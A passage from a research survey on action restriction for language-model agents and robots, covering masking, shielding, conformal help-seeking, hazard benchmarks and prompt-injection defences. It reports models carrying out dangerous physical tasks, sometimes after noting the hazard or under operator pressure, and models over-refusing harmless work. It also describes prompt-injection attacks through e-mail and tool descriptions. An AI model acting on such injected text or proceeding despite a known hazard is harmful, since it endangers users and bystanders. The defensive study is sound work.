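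These results are dated, since CALM has 117 million parameters and a current model would probably guess better. But the method also relies on failed actions doing little harm in text games. The agent tries candidates that fail, and a small classifier learns from the game's replies which ones to drop.

### Predicting the whole list

Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021), in *Modeling Worlds in Text*, set the harder task of predicting every entry on Jericho's list and nothing else. They collected about 24,000 examples from 27 games and trained a network to generate the list for the current state. On nine games that were not in its training data, the network produced 18% of the admissible actions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 19%, so roughly four in five of its predictions were wrong.

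The network learned commands that occur in almost every game, such as `go north`, but missed specific ones, such as hitting a monster with a sword. Those missed commands are often the ones that solve a puzzle. The task was also easier than it would be outside a simulator, because the inputs included the true list of admissible actions from the previous step and a graph of facts from inside the game, neither of which a robot would have.

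An agent that trains in a simulator can use the list there and do without it later. The agent in *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* sometimes took a random admissible action during training, and also learned which templates and objects the admissible actions contained. In testing, it composed its own commands from templates. It averaged 33% of the maximum score on ten games, compared with 15% for CALM with DRRN. But the agent trained separately on each game, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work in an environment that nobody has simulated.

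### Written preconditions

A designer who knows the rules can write down each action's preconditions and have software check them. ALFWorld does this with perfect knowledge of the state of the environment. A robot has to infer that state from its sensors, and an error in the inference can make a correct rule allow an impossible action or exclude a possible one.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to infer the facts while learning the task. One of their tasks is a small Sudoku in which the agent sees a picture of handwritten digits. A person writes the preconditions, for example that a 1 can go in a cell only if there is no other 1 in its row or column. A neural network then estimates how probable each possible set of facts $m$ is, given the picture $s$. The probability that action $a$ meets its precondition $\varphi_a$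 is the total for all the sets of facts in which $\varphi_a$ holds:

$$\hat P(a \mid s) = \sum_{m \text{ satisfies } \varphi_a} \Pr(m \mid s).$$

The network learns only from whether each move broke the rules, so nobody has to label the digits. If it predicted that a 1 was allowed but the move was illegal, training raises the probability it assigns to a 1 elsewhere in that row or column. A logical circuit assigns zero probability to impossible sets of facts, such as one cell containing both a 1 and a 2.

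When the agent acts, the software treats the most probable set of facts as true and masks every action whose precondition fails. Suppose the network gives a 60% probability that a digit is a 1 and a 40% probability that it is a 4. The software then masks placing another 1 in that row, which removes a legal move if the digit is really a 4.

Han and colleagues' agent made at least one illegal move in 2.5% of its attempts at the largest picture Sudoku, which had five rows and columns. The rate was 54% for PLPG, an earlier method that learns a softer mask, and 100% for ordinary PPO. Across all 16 tasks, which also included placing chess queens and colouring graphs, the agent's rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%. It made more illegal moves early in training, before the network could identify the state reliably.

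Written rules also let an agent learn more from each mistake. In one test, Han and colleagues trained two agents on a single illegal move. The agent that learned from a penalty became less likely to repeat that move, while the agent with written preconditions also avoided three related moves.

Puzzles suit this method because a few exact rules cover every case. Even the five-by-five Sudoku needs 125 basic facts and 782 logical clauses, and the circuit can grow exponentially as designers add more. A kitchen has many more facts to track, and its rules have exceptions, such as a drawer that sticks. The experiments did not include a language model or a robot.

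### Learning the mask from failed attempts

An agent can also learn which actions are valid by trying the ones it is unsure about. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies how many mistakes this takes. One of its motivating cases is building design, where each action refines a plan. Checking whether the new plan is acceptable may need a long simulation, so checking every possible plan in advance would take far too long.

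They assume that $d$ known features describe each combination of state and action, collected in a vector $\phi(s,a)$. The action is valid if the score

$$\phi(s,a)^\top u^*$$

is positive, where the weights $u^*$ are unknown. Trying an action reveals its exact score, and an invalid attempt ends the episode.

Suppose a robot doesn't know how much it can lift, and each attempt gives it a score equal to its limit minus the object's weight, in kilograms. Lifting 2 kg gives a score of 3, and trying to lift 6 kg fails with a score of −1. If the robot knows only that the score depends linearly on the weight, it can work out from these two results that its limit is 5 kg and avoid any further failures.

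More generally, the agent keeps every set of weights that fits the scores so far. An action is certainly valid if its score is positive under all of them, certainly invalid if its score is negative under all of them, and uncertain otherwise. Each time the agent tries an uncertain action, it gets a new equation for the $d$ unknown weights. An agent that never tries a certainly invalid action therefore makes at most $d$ mistakes, however many actions there are.

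The timing of those mistakes also matters. An invalid action at the start of a ten-step episode loses the rewards of all ten steps, while one at the end loses only the last. Reboul and colleagues propose an algorithm that tries to test uncertain actions when a mistake would lose little reward. In simulations of 1,000 small random environments, it did only slightly better than a simpler algorithm when both started with no knowledge of the mask. Its advantage was larger when both started with a mask from a similar task.

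The guarantee of at most $d$ mistakes depends on knowing the exact score. A robot that drops an object usually learns only that the lift failed, not how many kilograms over the limit the object was. That gives an inequality instead of an equation, so the guarantee no longer follows. The theory also doesn't make the mistakes harmless, so it is better suited to a design program that can reject a bad plan than to a robot that might start a fire.

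### Missing actions and wrongly included ones

An estimated list can include an action that won't work or leave out one that would. If the agent tries a wrongly included action, it fails in the way the list was supposed to prevent, but if it receives an error message, it can at least try something else. A missing action is harder to notice, because every action in the log may be admissible while the agent makes no progress.

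A necessary action is also more likely to be missing in a longer task. If each of 20 necessary actions has a 90% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, all 20 are available only 12% of the time. Many tasks have more than one solution, which makes this less of a problem, but trying again may not help. CALM produces its candidates once for each state, so an agent that returns to the same state finds the same action missing.

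Making the list longer reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. The best compromise depends on what each costs. Suppose the agent will try an action if it is on the list, gaining $b$ if the action works and losing $c$ if it fails. If $p$ is the probability that it works, listing it is worthwhile when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

In a text game where success is worth nine wasted steps, the agent should try any action with more than a 10% chance of succeeding. If a robot's failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 99%. The 50% threshold that Zabounidis and colleagues used for their predicted masks makes sense when a failure does as much harm as a success does good. A robot with a high threshold will therefore have a short list, which will often lack the action it needs.

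### Choosing when the useful action is missing

One of the *Zork I* walkthroughs that Yao and colleagues print contains such a case. The player has climbed down into a dark cellar, carrying a switched-off lantern. Someone has barred the trap door above, and the game warns that a monster called a grue is likely to eat the player. The walkthrough's next command is `turn on lantern`, which is in Jericho's list but not among CALM's 30 candidates. CALM's candidates include `sleep`, `sing`, `shout` and `turn off lamp`.

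DRRN still has to choose one of the candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three candidates, that it has learned these Q-values:

| Command | Q-value | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| `north` | −5 | 42% |
| `south` | −5 | 42% |
| `wait` | −6 | 16% |

All three actions are bad, but their probabilities have to add up to 100%. The probabilities would be the same if the values were 5, 5 and 4, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the values. They therefore don't show that the agent should do something else. If `turn on lantern` were on the list with a value of 5, the agent would choose it more than 99.9% of the time.

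Suppose the list also contains "ask a person", with a value of −1 because asking takes time. The agent would ask about 96% of the time, and the person could tell it to light the lantern. Options for declining the rest of the list have different uses. "None of these" can prompt the software to generate more candidates. "Stop" is the right choice when the task is impossible, as in the laundry task with no washing machine. "Ask a person" helps when someone else has information the agent lacks.

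A language model may not use such an option when it should. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that a model checking a robot's proposed movements may pick a faulty one even when "none of the above" is available. The designer therefore also needs a rule for how confident the model must be before the robot acts.

### KnowNo

Ren and colleagues derived such a rule for a robot planner called KnowNo. At each step, a language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability, which KnowNo uses to select the plausible options. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and if the right answer is E, the person supplies the missing action.

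The threshold for a plausible option comes from a method called *conformal prediction*. The calibration works as follows:

1. The researchers collect $N$ example scenarios, 400 in their experiments, and label the correct option in each.
2. For each scenario, they record how far the model's probability for the correct option falls short of 1. If the model gave it 0.7, the score is 0.3.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$.
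4. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the cut-off is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the model assigns 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl. Both remain, so the robot asks which one to use. Without this step, the robot would take the plastic bowl, which is correct here, but if the two probabilities were reversed it would take the metal bowl without asking.

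The guarantee depends on how the new scenario's score ranks among those of the 400 examples. If the scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 possible positions. The probability that it falls at or below the cut-off is at least 341/401, or just over 85%, in which case KnowNo keeps the correct option. The 85% is an average over possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set could give a worse threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore lower the error rate, to about 11% by their formula, so that the 85% holds for 99% of the sets they might have collected.

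The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model makes the robot ask for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. When the robot always took the most probable option without asking, 62% of its plans were correct. With the older model GPT-3.5, KnowNo again chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, but it asked for help in 86%.

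### What the guarantee assumes

The new scenarios have to be *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change their probabilities. This condition would not hold if a robot were calibrated in one office kitchen and then moved to a restaurant.

Tasks with several steps add a difficulty, because each action affects the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, recording the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step, so a sequence counts as covered only if every step is. This still assumes that the calibration sequences and new sequences are exchangeable (roughly, that they come from the same source), and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes exchangeability as less plausible in sequential settings.

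KnowNo also assumes that the text describes every relevant object, that people answer correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The last assumption often failed in the kitchen test, where 87% of the plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the average success rate across scenarios, not to the rate for each type. If one in ten requests involved a metal bowl and the robot got every one of them wrong, it could still succeed 90% of the time and meet its target. All errors also count equally, whether the robot burns out a microwave or misplaces an apple.

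### Asking less, and noticing when no action will work

A robot that constantly asks for help saves people little work. When KnowNo sorted toy food over several steps, it met its target of 75% but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. *CoFineLLM* trains the language model to leave fewer plausible options after calibration, and reports that this substantially reduces how much help the planner needs.

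Yuan and colleagues dropped the assumption that the robot can do whatever the planner chooses. In their system, UPS, the robot's control program proposes ten movements. A learned model predicts the result of each one, and a model that reads images and text describes these results in words. The descriptions become the options, together with "none of the above". After calibration, the robot has three possible responses:

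- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question, such as which hole the block should go in.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide its arm, and learns from the correction.

Getting the model to use "none of the above" took extra work. In one example, a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. The model tends to choose that hole without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. UPS therefore first prompts the model to list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is, then rates the options under each meaning, so the chance that the user is left-handed counts towards "none of the above".

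When instructions were ambiguous, asking questions raised the success rate by a further 15 percentage points over a version that relied on the model's uncalibrated choice. Each task had only 20 such trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain. UPS also needed less help than two methods designed to collect corrections from people. In a task of placing a cup in a bin, people intervened on 6% of steps with UPS, 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. These figures count a question as a single step, since answering one is much easier than guiding the arm.

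## Can a restricted action set prevent harm?

A restricted action set prevents any harm that requires an excluded action. If software derives the set from a safety rule, it can prevent other harms too, provided that the rule covers them and the software knows the true state of the environment. An ordinary admissible-action list is not derived from such a rule. In a simulated kitchen, it may include both `put fork in microwave` and `turn on microwave`, which are harmless separately but can start a fire together.

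### Admissible and permitted actions

An action's safety and its admissibility both depend on the situation, but on different facts about it. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) defines 41 household hazards, each as an action, the objects involved and the properties that make it dangerous. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe when the burner is cold but dangerous when it is hot. The action's preconditions hold in both cases, so a list of admissible actions would include it either way.

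Some researchers include safety in the definition of a valid action. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid only if its preconditions hold and it has no catastrophic outcome. One mask can enforce both conditions, but someone has to specify which outcomes are catastrophic. A simulator that tests commands by executing them checks only whether they work, so it would allow an agent to turn on a microwave with a fork inside.

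### Shielding

*Shielding* computes the permitted actions from a rule. The method of Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, needs a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. Before training starts, the software does the following:

1. It combines the rule and the model into one set of states. Each state records the situation and anything in the past that the rule depends on.
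2. It removes the states in which the agent has broken the rule.
3. It removes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.

If $W$ is the set of states that remain, the agent may choose in state $g$ only from

$$A_{\text{safe}}(g) = \{a : \text{every next state the model allows after } a \text{ is in } W\}.$$

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. They write the rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the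 next step". With one step per second, part of the rule is

$$G(0 < \text{level} < 100) \;\wedge\; G\bigl((\text{closed} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\bigr).$$

The second half means that a valve that has just opened stays open for two more steps.

Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 95 litres. If the agent opens the valve, it has to stay open, and after three seconds the level could be 101. The shield therefore removes `open` from the list whenever the level is above 93, because three seconds at 2 litres per second would raise the level from 93 to 99. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 95 litres, because the level could be at most 97 a second later.

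Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one action left, and that the shield removes an action only if some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation. These results depend on the model. If the valve actually lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can take the level to 102. If it never lets in more than 1 litre per second, opening it at 96 would be safe, but the shield forbids it. The rule also has to cover the harm. This one covers only the water level and the valve, so it gives no protection against scalding water.

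The shield can also act after the agent chooses, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. The agent may then never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The μRTS agents had a similar problem when their action mask was removed.

### How planners handle hazardous tasks

A kitchen has far more objects and hazards than a water tank, so a complete rule and model are much harder to write. Without them, safety depends on whether the language model detects the danger and acts on it.

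*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a restricted action set prevents harm, using 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. The agents had 17 high-level actions, such as finding, opening and pouring, and the software checked that each action was feasible before carrying it out. Nine agent designs ran on GPT-4. On 300 tasks with an explicit hazardous goal, such as breaking a vase, the most cautious design refused 10% and most designs refused none. The designs achieved the hazardous goal in 16% to 60% of cases, and the low figures were mostly due to poor planning. Yin and colleagues compared each agent's success on safe and hazardous tasks of similar length, and estimated that agents refused or deliberately failed at most about a quarter of the hazardous tasks.

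Models much newer than GPT-4 have also carried out dangerous instructions. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five hazardous tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, stick a screwdriver in a toaster, drop a power bank in a pot of water, mix ammonia with bleach, and stab a doll. Each row of the table covers the same models, and only the way they received the task and responded differs.

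| Interface | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A user asks for instructions in text | 73% |
| The model writes a program with pick-and-place commands | 25% |
| The model sees camera images and sets gripper positions | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |

These results come from a simulation. On the real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the gripper positions. The pick-and-place commands restricted the models much more than free control of the gripper did, but the models refused only slightly more often when using them.

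*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard, such as clearing away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. In each of the eleven tasks, the safe response was to decline and tell a person. If a model declined, a scripted operator urged it up to three times to go ahead. Across six current models, unsafe actions rose from 14% of attempts when the model answered a question about an imagined robot to 47% when it controlled a simulated arm. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% throughout. Claude Fable 5.2 showed no clear trend, but while controlling the arm it acted on the original instruction in only two of 220 attempts and gave way to the operator's urging in another 54.

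GPT-6 Astra did much worse in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026). Controlling a real robot arm, it refused none of 15 instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. It attempted all of them and completed four. The available actions may partly explain the difference. Alt's robot had a command for speaking to the operator, while the only way to decline in Grover's setup was `give_up`, which the prompt reserved for unachievable goals. The tasks and prompts also differed, and neither study varied only the option to decline.

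Some models noticed the hazard and went ahead anyway, while others missed it. In Alt's study, the models had pointed out the hazard before 73% of their unsafe attempts. DeepSeek's model, for instance, noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and poured the bleach in anyway. In Sun and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the most common pattern was for a model to mistake the object for something else and never recognise the danger. In the 174 trials where a model went along with the burner task, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers when asked in text.

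### Judging one action and planning many

Farag and colleagues measured the gap between recognising hazards and avoiding them. They first asked nine models whether single actions were safe, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples. The models then planned 243 household tasks, which averaged about 22 steps, in kitchens with about 12 potential hazards each. A safe plan always existed, and the prompt described the kitchen completely. The table shows four of the models, all from 2025. The last three columns give the share of plans that achieved the goal without any hazard.

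| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions judged unsafe | Basic prompt | With safety examples and guidelines | With self-review as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 23% | 36% | 76% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 21% | 26% | 54% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 16% | 25% | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 7% | 16% | 31% | 31% |

Some of the gap arises because the single-action test reminded the models to consider safety, while the basic prompt contained no safety advice. But even with examples, guidelines and a review of its own plan, Qwen3-32B, the most accurate model at judging single actions, produced a safe and successful plan less than a third of the time. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) reports a similar gap for Gemini 2.5, which answered 92.5% of questions about household hazards correctly but dealt with only 60.1% of hazards while acting.

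### Checking plans against rules

If models recognise hazards when asked, a separate check could catch those the planner ignores. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect every planned step and stop the agent if a step looked unsafe. This blocked some hazardous actions, but it also rejected many safe tasks and made almost no difference on longer ones. In one longer task, the agent had to cook a potato on a burner and then water a plant, and safety required turning the burner off within two steps. Checking each step can miss this kind of hazard because every step in the plan can look safe even when the plan leaves out a necessary one.

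A shield could enforce this requirement as

$$G\bigl(\text{turn on} \rightarrow (X\,\text{turn off} \vee XX\,\text{turn off})\bigr).$$

After turning the burner on, the agent could take one other action, but the next list would then contain only `turn off burner`. The shield would also forbid turning the burner on whenever the agent could not be sure of turning it off in time. It can do this because its state includes how long the burner has been on, which a check of a single step leaves out.

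A simpler option is to write rules that run just before an action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing them. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. A rule for the microwave could be triggered by `turn on`, check for metal inside and stop the action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that their rules eliminated all hazardous actions in tests with SafeAgentBench tasks and took only milliseconds to run. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, about 96% of what they flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. The result for the o1-written rules is a better guide to how this approach would handle hazards that nobody has written a rule for.

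*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that generates rules for each scene. A designer writes general principles, such as not harming people. A language model that never sees the user's request reads the robot's map and turns the principles into rules in temporal logic, such as a ban on driving to the spot where a person is standing. Ordinary software then checks the planner's proposed actions against these rules. If the plan breaks one, the robot instead follows a plan that satisfies them all.

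Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner. In three kinds of simulated environment, they used 70 harmful requests worded to get past the planner's own refusals. The planner produced a harmful plan in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. In a separate test in the office environments, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the rule-writing model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it wrote the rules directly.

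RoboGuard's software always enforces the rules it receives, so the remaining failures came from rules that were missing or wrong. In some tests, the rule-writing model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The rules also depend on the robot's map. When a user told the real robot to find and hit a person, RoboGuard had no rule against it at first because the map contained no people. It added a rule when the robot detected somebody, but would not have done so if the detector had missed the person.

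Grover proposes a check that needs no written rules. Before the robot moves, the software shows the camera images to the model that controls it and asks whether the model would carry out the instruction. GPT-6 Astra declined all 15 of the harmful instructions it had attempted as a controller and accepted all 15 harmless ones. Grover ran this check on recorded images from the start of each trial, so the results don't show whether it would work in a live system or catch a hazard that arises after the robot starts moving.

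### Is a small action set a safe one?

A small action set can prevent some harm because a robot cannot do what it has no command for. If Sun and colleagues' robot had been limited to a fixed set of skills that excluded pouring, it could not have mixed the ammonia and the bleach. A shopping agent with no purchase button cannot spend money. These restrictions hold even when the language model misunderstands the task or a user persuades it to attempt something harmful, as long as no other action has the same effect.

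Even a very small action set allows a lot of harm. A robot that can only pick things up and put them down can still put the can on the burner, the screwdriver in the toaster and the power bank in the water. These two skills are also enough for all three of Grover's tasks, which were to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's plate and a knife in a toy basket. The robot needs these skills for almost any useful work, so a designer cannot simply remove them.

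Excluding individual commands does little to prevent harmful sequences of commands. A fork and a microwave are dangerous only in combination, and a burner only if the agent leaves it on. When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its own plans in Farag and colleagues' tests, 62% of the tasks it finished unsafely were unsafe because of how it left the kitchen, for instance with an appliance running. A shield can prevent this kind of harm if somebody has written a rule for it.

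Many harms are not covered by any rule. The software in Grover's setup limited only how far and how fast the arm could move, so the arm could put a knife in a toy basket while staying well within those limits. Adding a rule about knives and toys would still not cover the vitamins or the chocolate.

Even a complete rule fails if the software has wrong information about the situation. Two of the models that Sun and colleagues tested described the doll as a bag, so a rule against stabbing dolls would not have applied if it had relied on their description. Similarly, if the water tank's gauge shows 90 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield will let the agent open the valve, and the tank may overflow.

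Finally, a restricted set can cause harm if it leaves out the safe response, such as stopping or asking a person.

### Safe tasks that get blocked

A stricter check usually stops more harmless work. If a check wrongly blocks 2% of safe steps, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 36% of safe plans with 22 steps. In Farag and colleagues' single-action test, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly judged 23% of safe actions to be unsafe, but those examples involved objects that are often dangerous, so the rate across the steps of a whole plan would probably be lower. Self-review raised the share of GPT-5 mini's plans without hazards from 61% to 70%, but it also lowered the share that achieved the goal from 80% to 61%.

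Small tests can easily miss that a safety check blocks some safe tasks. RoboGuard let the robot complete all ten safe tasks that Ravichandran and colleagues tried, but a check that wrongly blocked one safe task in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time.

Caution can keep current models from finishing harmless tasks. In Alt's harmless versions of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra left 28% unfinished when it controlled the robot, and GPT-6.1 Sol left 20%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. The GPT models often stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. Some tasks went unfinished after a failed movement, which had nothing to do with caution.

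In another version of the tasks, the robot could do the job safely in a different way, such as by putting the knife on a clear strip of worktop. Both GPT models took no unsafe actions while controlling the robot, but they declined or asked a question in 84% of attempts and finished the job in 16%. Claude Fable 5.2 finished it safely in 53% of attempts and acted unsafely in 3%.

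## Do fixed actions protect tool-using agents from injected instructions?

An agent that never reads the results of its actions can't be hijacked through them, but it also can't adapt to them. Most designs therefore let the agent read the results but limit which tools it can use, whom it can write to, or the order of its steps. In tests, these limits stop most attacks, but some also prevent much of the agent's ordinary work. They also give little control over free text, such as the body of an e-mail.

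### Instructions hidden in data

A *prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow someone else's instructions instead of the user's. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their e-mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward an invoice to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the message as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell instructions from data, so it may forward the invoice. An attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a calendar invitation.

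*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether agents follow injected instructions. It simulates an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, and pairing these with attackers' goals gives 629 security tests. In one banking task, the agent must pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker's goal is to make it send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *Attack success* is the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and *task completion* is the share of user tasks it finishes.

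The agents act through *tools*, functions that other software runs for them. A tool call is a filled-in action template. In `send_money(recipient, amount, subject, date)`, the tool is the pattern and its arguments are the slots. Paying the landlord and paying a thief use the same template, and the bank can execute both, so both calls are admissible. Only the payment to the landlord is permitted, so a list of admissible actions would offer no protection here.

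### The action-selector pattern

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict solution called the *action-selector pattern*. The model translates a request into one or more predefined actions, and the results never return to the model. In the paper's example, a customer-service chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, refer the customer to the settings page for their password, or refer them there for their payment details. The order record never reaches the model, so the model can't read any instructions hidden in it.

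This rules out every attack that depends on the model reading a web page, file or message that an action has retrieved. The protection comes from the design, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording or on how well the model resists manipulation. The request itself can still contain injected instructions, for example if a customer pastes in text from a malicious website. The model might then choose the wrong action, but only from the list. If the actions have slots, the pasted text could also affect what the model puts in them.

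Restricting an agent to fixed actions limits what it can do. In another of the paper's examples, a user might ask an assistant that organises files to find all tax-related documents and move them to one folder. An action selector can't read a document to judge whether it concerns tax, so a programmer would have to build that judgement into a predefined command, which would remove most of the reason for using a language model.

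### One purchase under three designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle from an online shop. At checkout, the agent reads on the page that customers must log in first, and the shop then e-mails a one-time code, though the user mentioned neither step.

An unrestricted agent with every tool can read the notice, log in, find the code in the inbox and pay. But the inbox may also contain an attacker's message with instructions to send money somewhere else. The agent has to follow the shop's notice and ignore the attacker's message, even though both are outside text with instructions for a step the user didn't mention.

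Before it reads anything, a second agent commits to a plan to search for the kettle, add it to the basket and pay. The attacker's message can't add a step to this plan, but the shop's notice can't either, so the purchase fails at the login page.

An action selector would call something like `buy(kettle)`. This works if a programmer has written a routine that handles the login and the code. The routine fails at the first interruption the programmer didn't foresee, such as a question about delivery.

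Grounding and security conflict here because the observations that help the agent adapt also carry the attacker's text. The household agents in ALFWorld had to look before acting too, but their observations contained no injected instructions.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict with 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. It tested several defences. The tool filter chooses the agent's tools before it starts. CaMeL has the model write a complete program in advance and controls where data can flow. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions as it works. DRIFT starts from a plan, but a second check can approve departures from it. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025.

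| Defence | Task completion, no attack | Task completion, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 57.0% | 20.6% |
| Tool filter | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 16.1% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 33.0% | 1.1% |

The zero attack success rates mean little on their own, because an agent that completes almost no tasks is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions. DRIFT's result is more informative because it stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and kept more than half of the completed tasks.

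The test is designed to be difficult for defences that plan ahead. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring a change of plan, so the two benchmarks are close to opposite extremes in how often plans must change. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. In the kettle example, asking the user would be a reasonable way to get past the login page.

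### Choosing the tools for each task

The tool filter works much better when the agent can foresee which tools it will need. In the procedure *ToolFence* (2026) describes, a model first reads the user's task and the descriptions of all the tools, then picks the relevant ones. The agent works with only those tools. Because the model picks them before the agent reads any e-mail or web page, text in those sources can't add a tool to the list.

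With GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the filter lowered attack success on AgentDojo to 7.5%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for 76 of the tasks. Attack success was 45.7% without a defence and 6.5% with the filter. When there was no attack, the agent completed 67.1% of tasks without a defence and 69.7% with the filter. With a classifier meant to detect injected text, attack success was similar, at 7.9%, but task completion fell to 42.1%.

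The filter works well on AgentDojo because many of the user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker usually needs the agent to send or change something. An agent that has to summarise e-mails doesn't get a tool for sending them. But in 17% of the tests, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack. For example, an agent needs a payment tool to pay a bill, and the same tool can pay the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a risk they didn't test. If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, text injected during an early task could take effect later, when the agent has the tools the attack needs.

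The filter's effect on ordinary work varies widely. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which tested three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the filter lowered the success rate of attacks in tool results from 18.1% to zero, but it also lowered task completion from 64.6% to 27.1%. A designer therefore can't assume from the average over all of AgentDojo that the filter will interfere little with a particular job.

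Attackers can also target the model that chooses the tools, because it reads tool descriptions that outsiders may have written. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a small test with one malicious tool in the catalogue. The model selected this tool in all 39 tasks when its description included a demand to select it, but never with two milder descriptions. In a separate test on six tasks, attacks through tool results succeeded in 14.8% of runs in the ordinary setup and in none of 108 runs when the agent had only two or three tools. The short list helped because it usually left out the tools the attacker needed, but this protection depends on the attacker not influencing which tools are chosen.

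### Rules that depend on earlier steps

With a tool list, a tool is either available or unavailable for the whole task. Many security rules depend instead on what has already happened. For example, a customer-service agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that enforces such rules. Their rule for looking up an order has four parts. The agent must already have searched for the customer by e-mail address, the search must have succeeded, the order must exist, and it must belong to that customer. Agent-C applies the rule as follows:

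1. It keeps a record of every tool call and its result.
2. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds the call to the record and looks up any further facts it needs, such as who owns the order.
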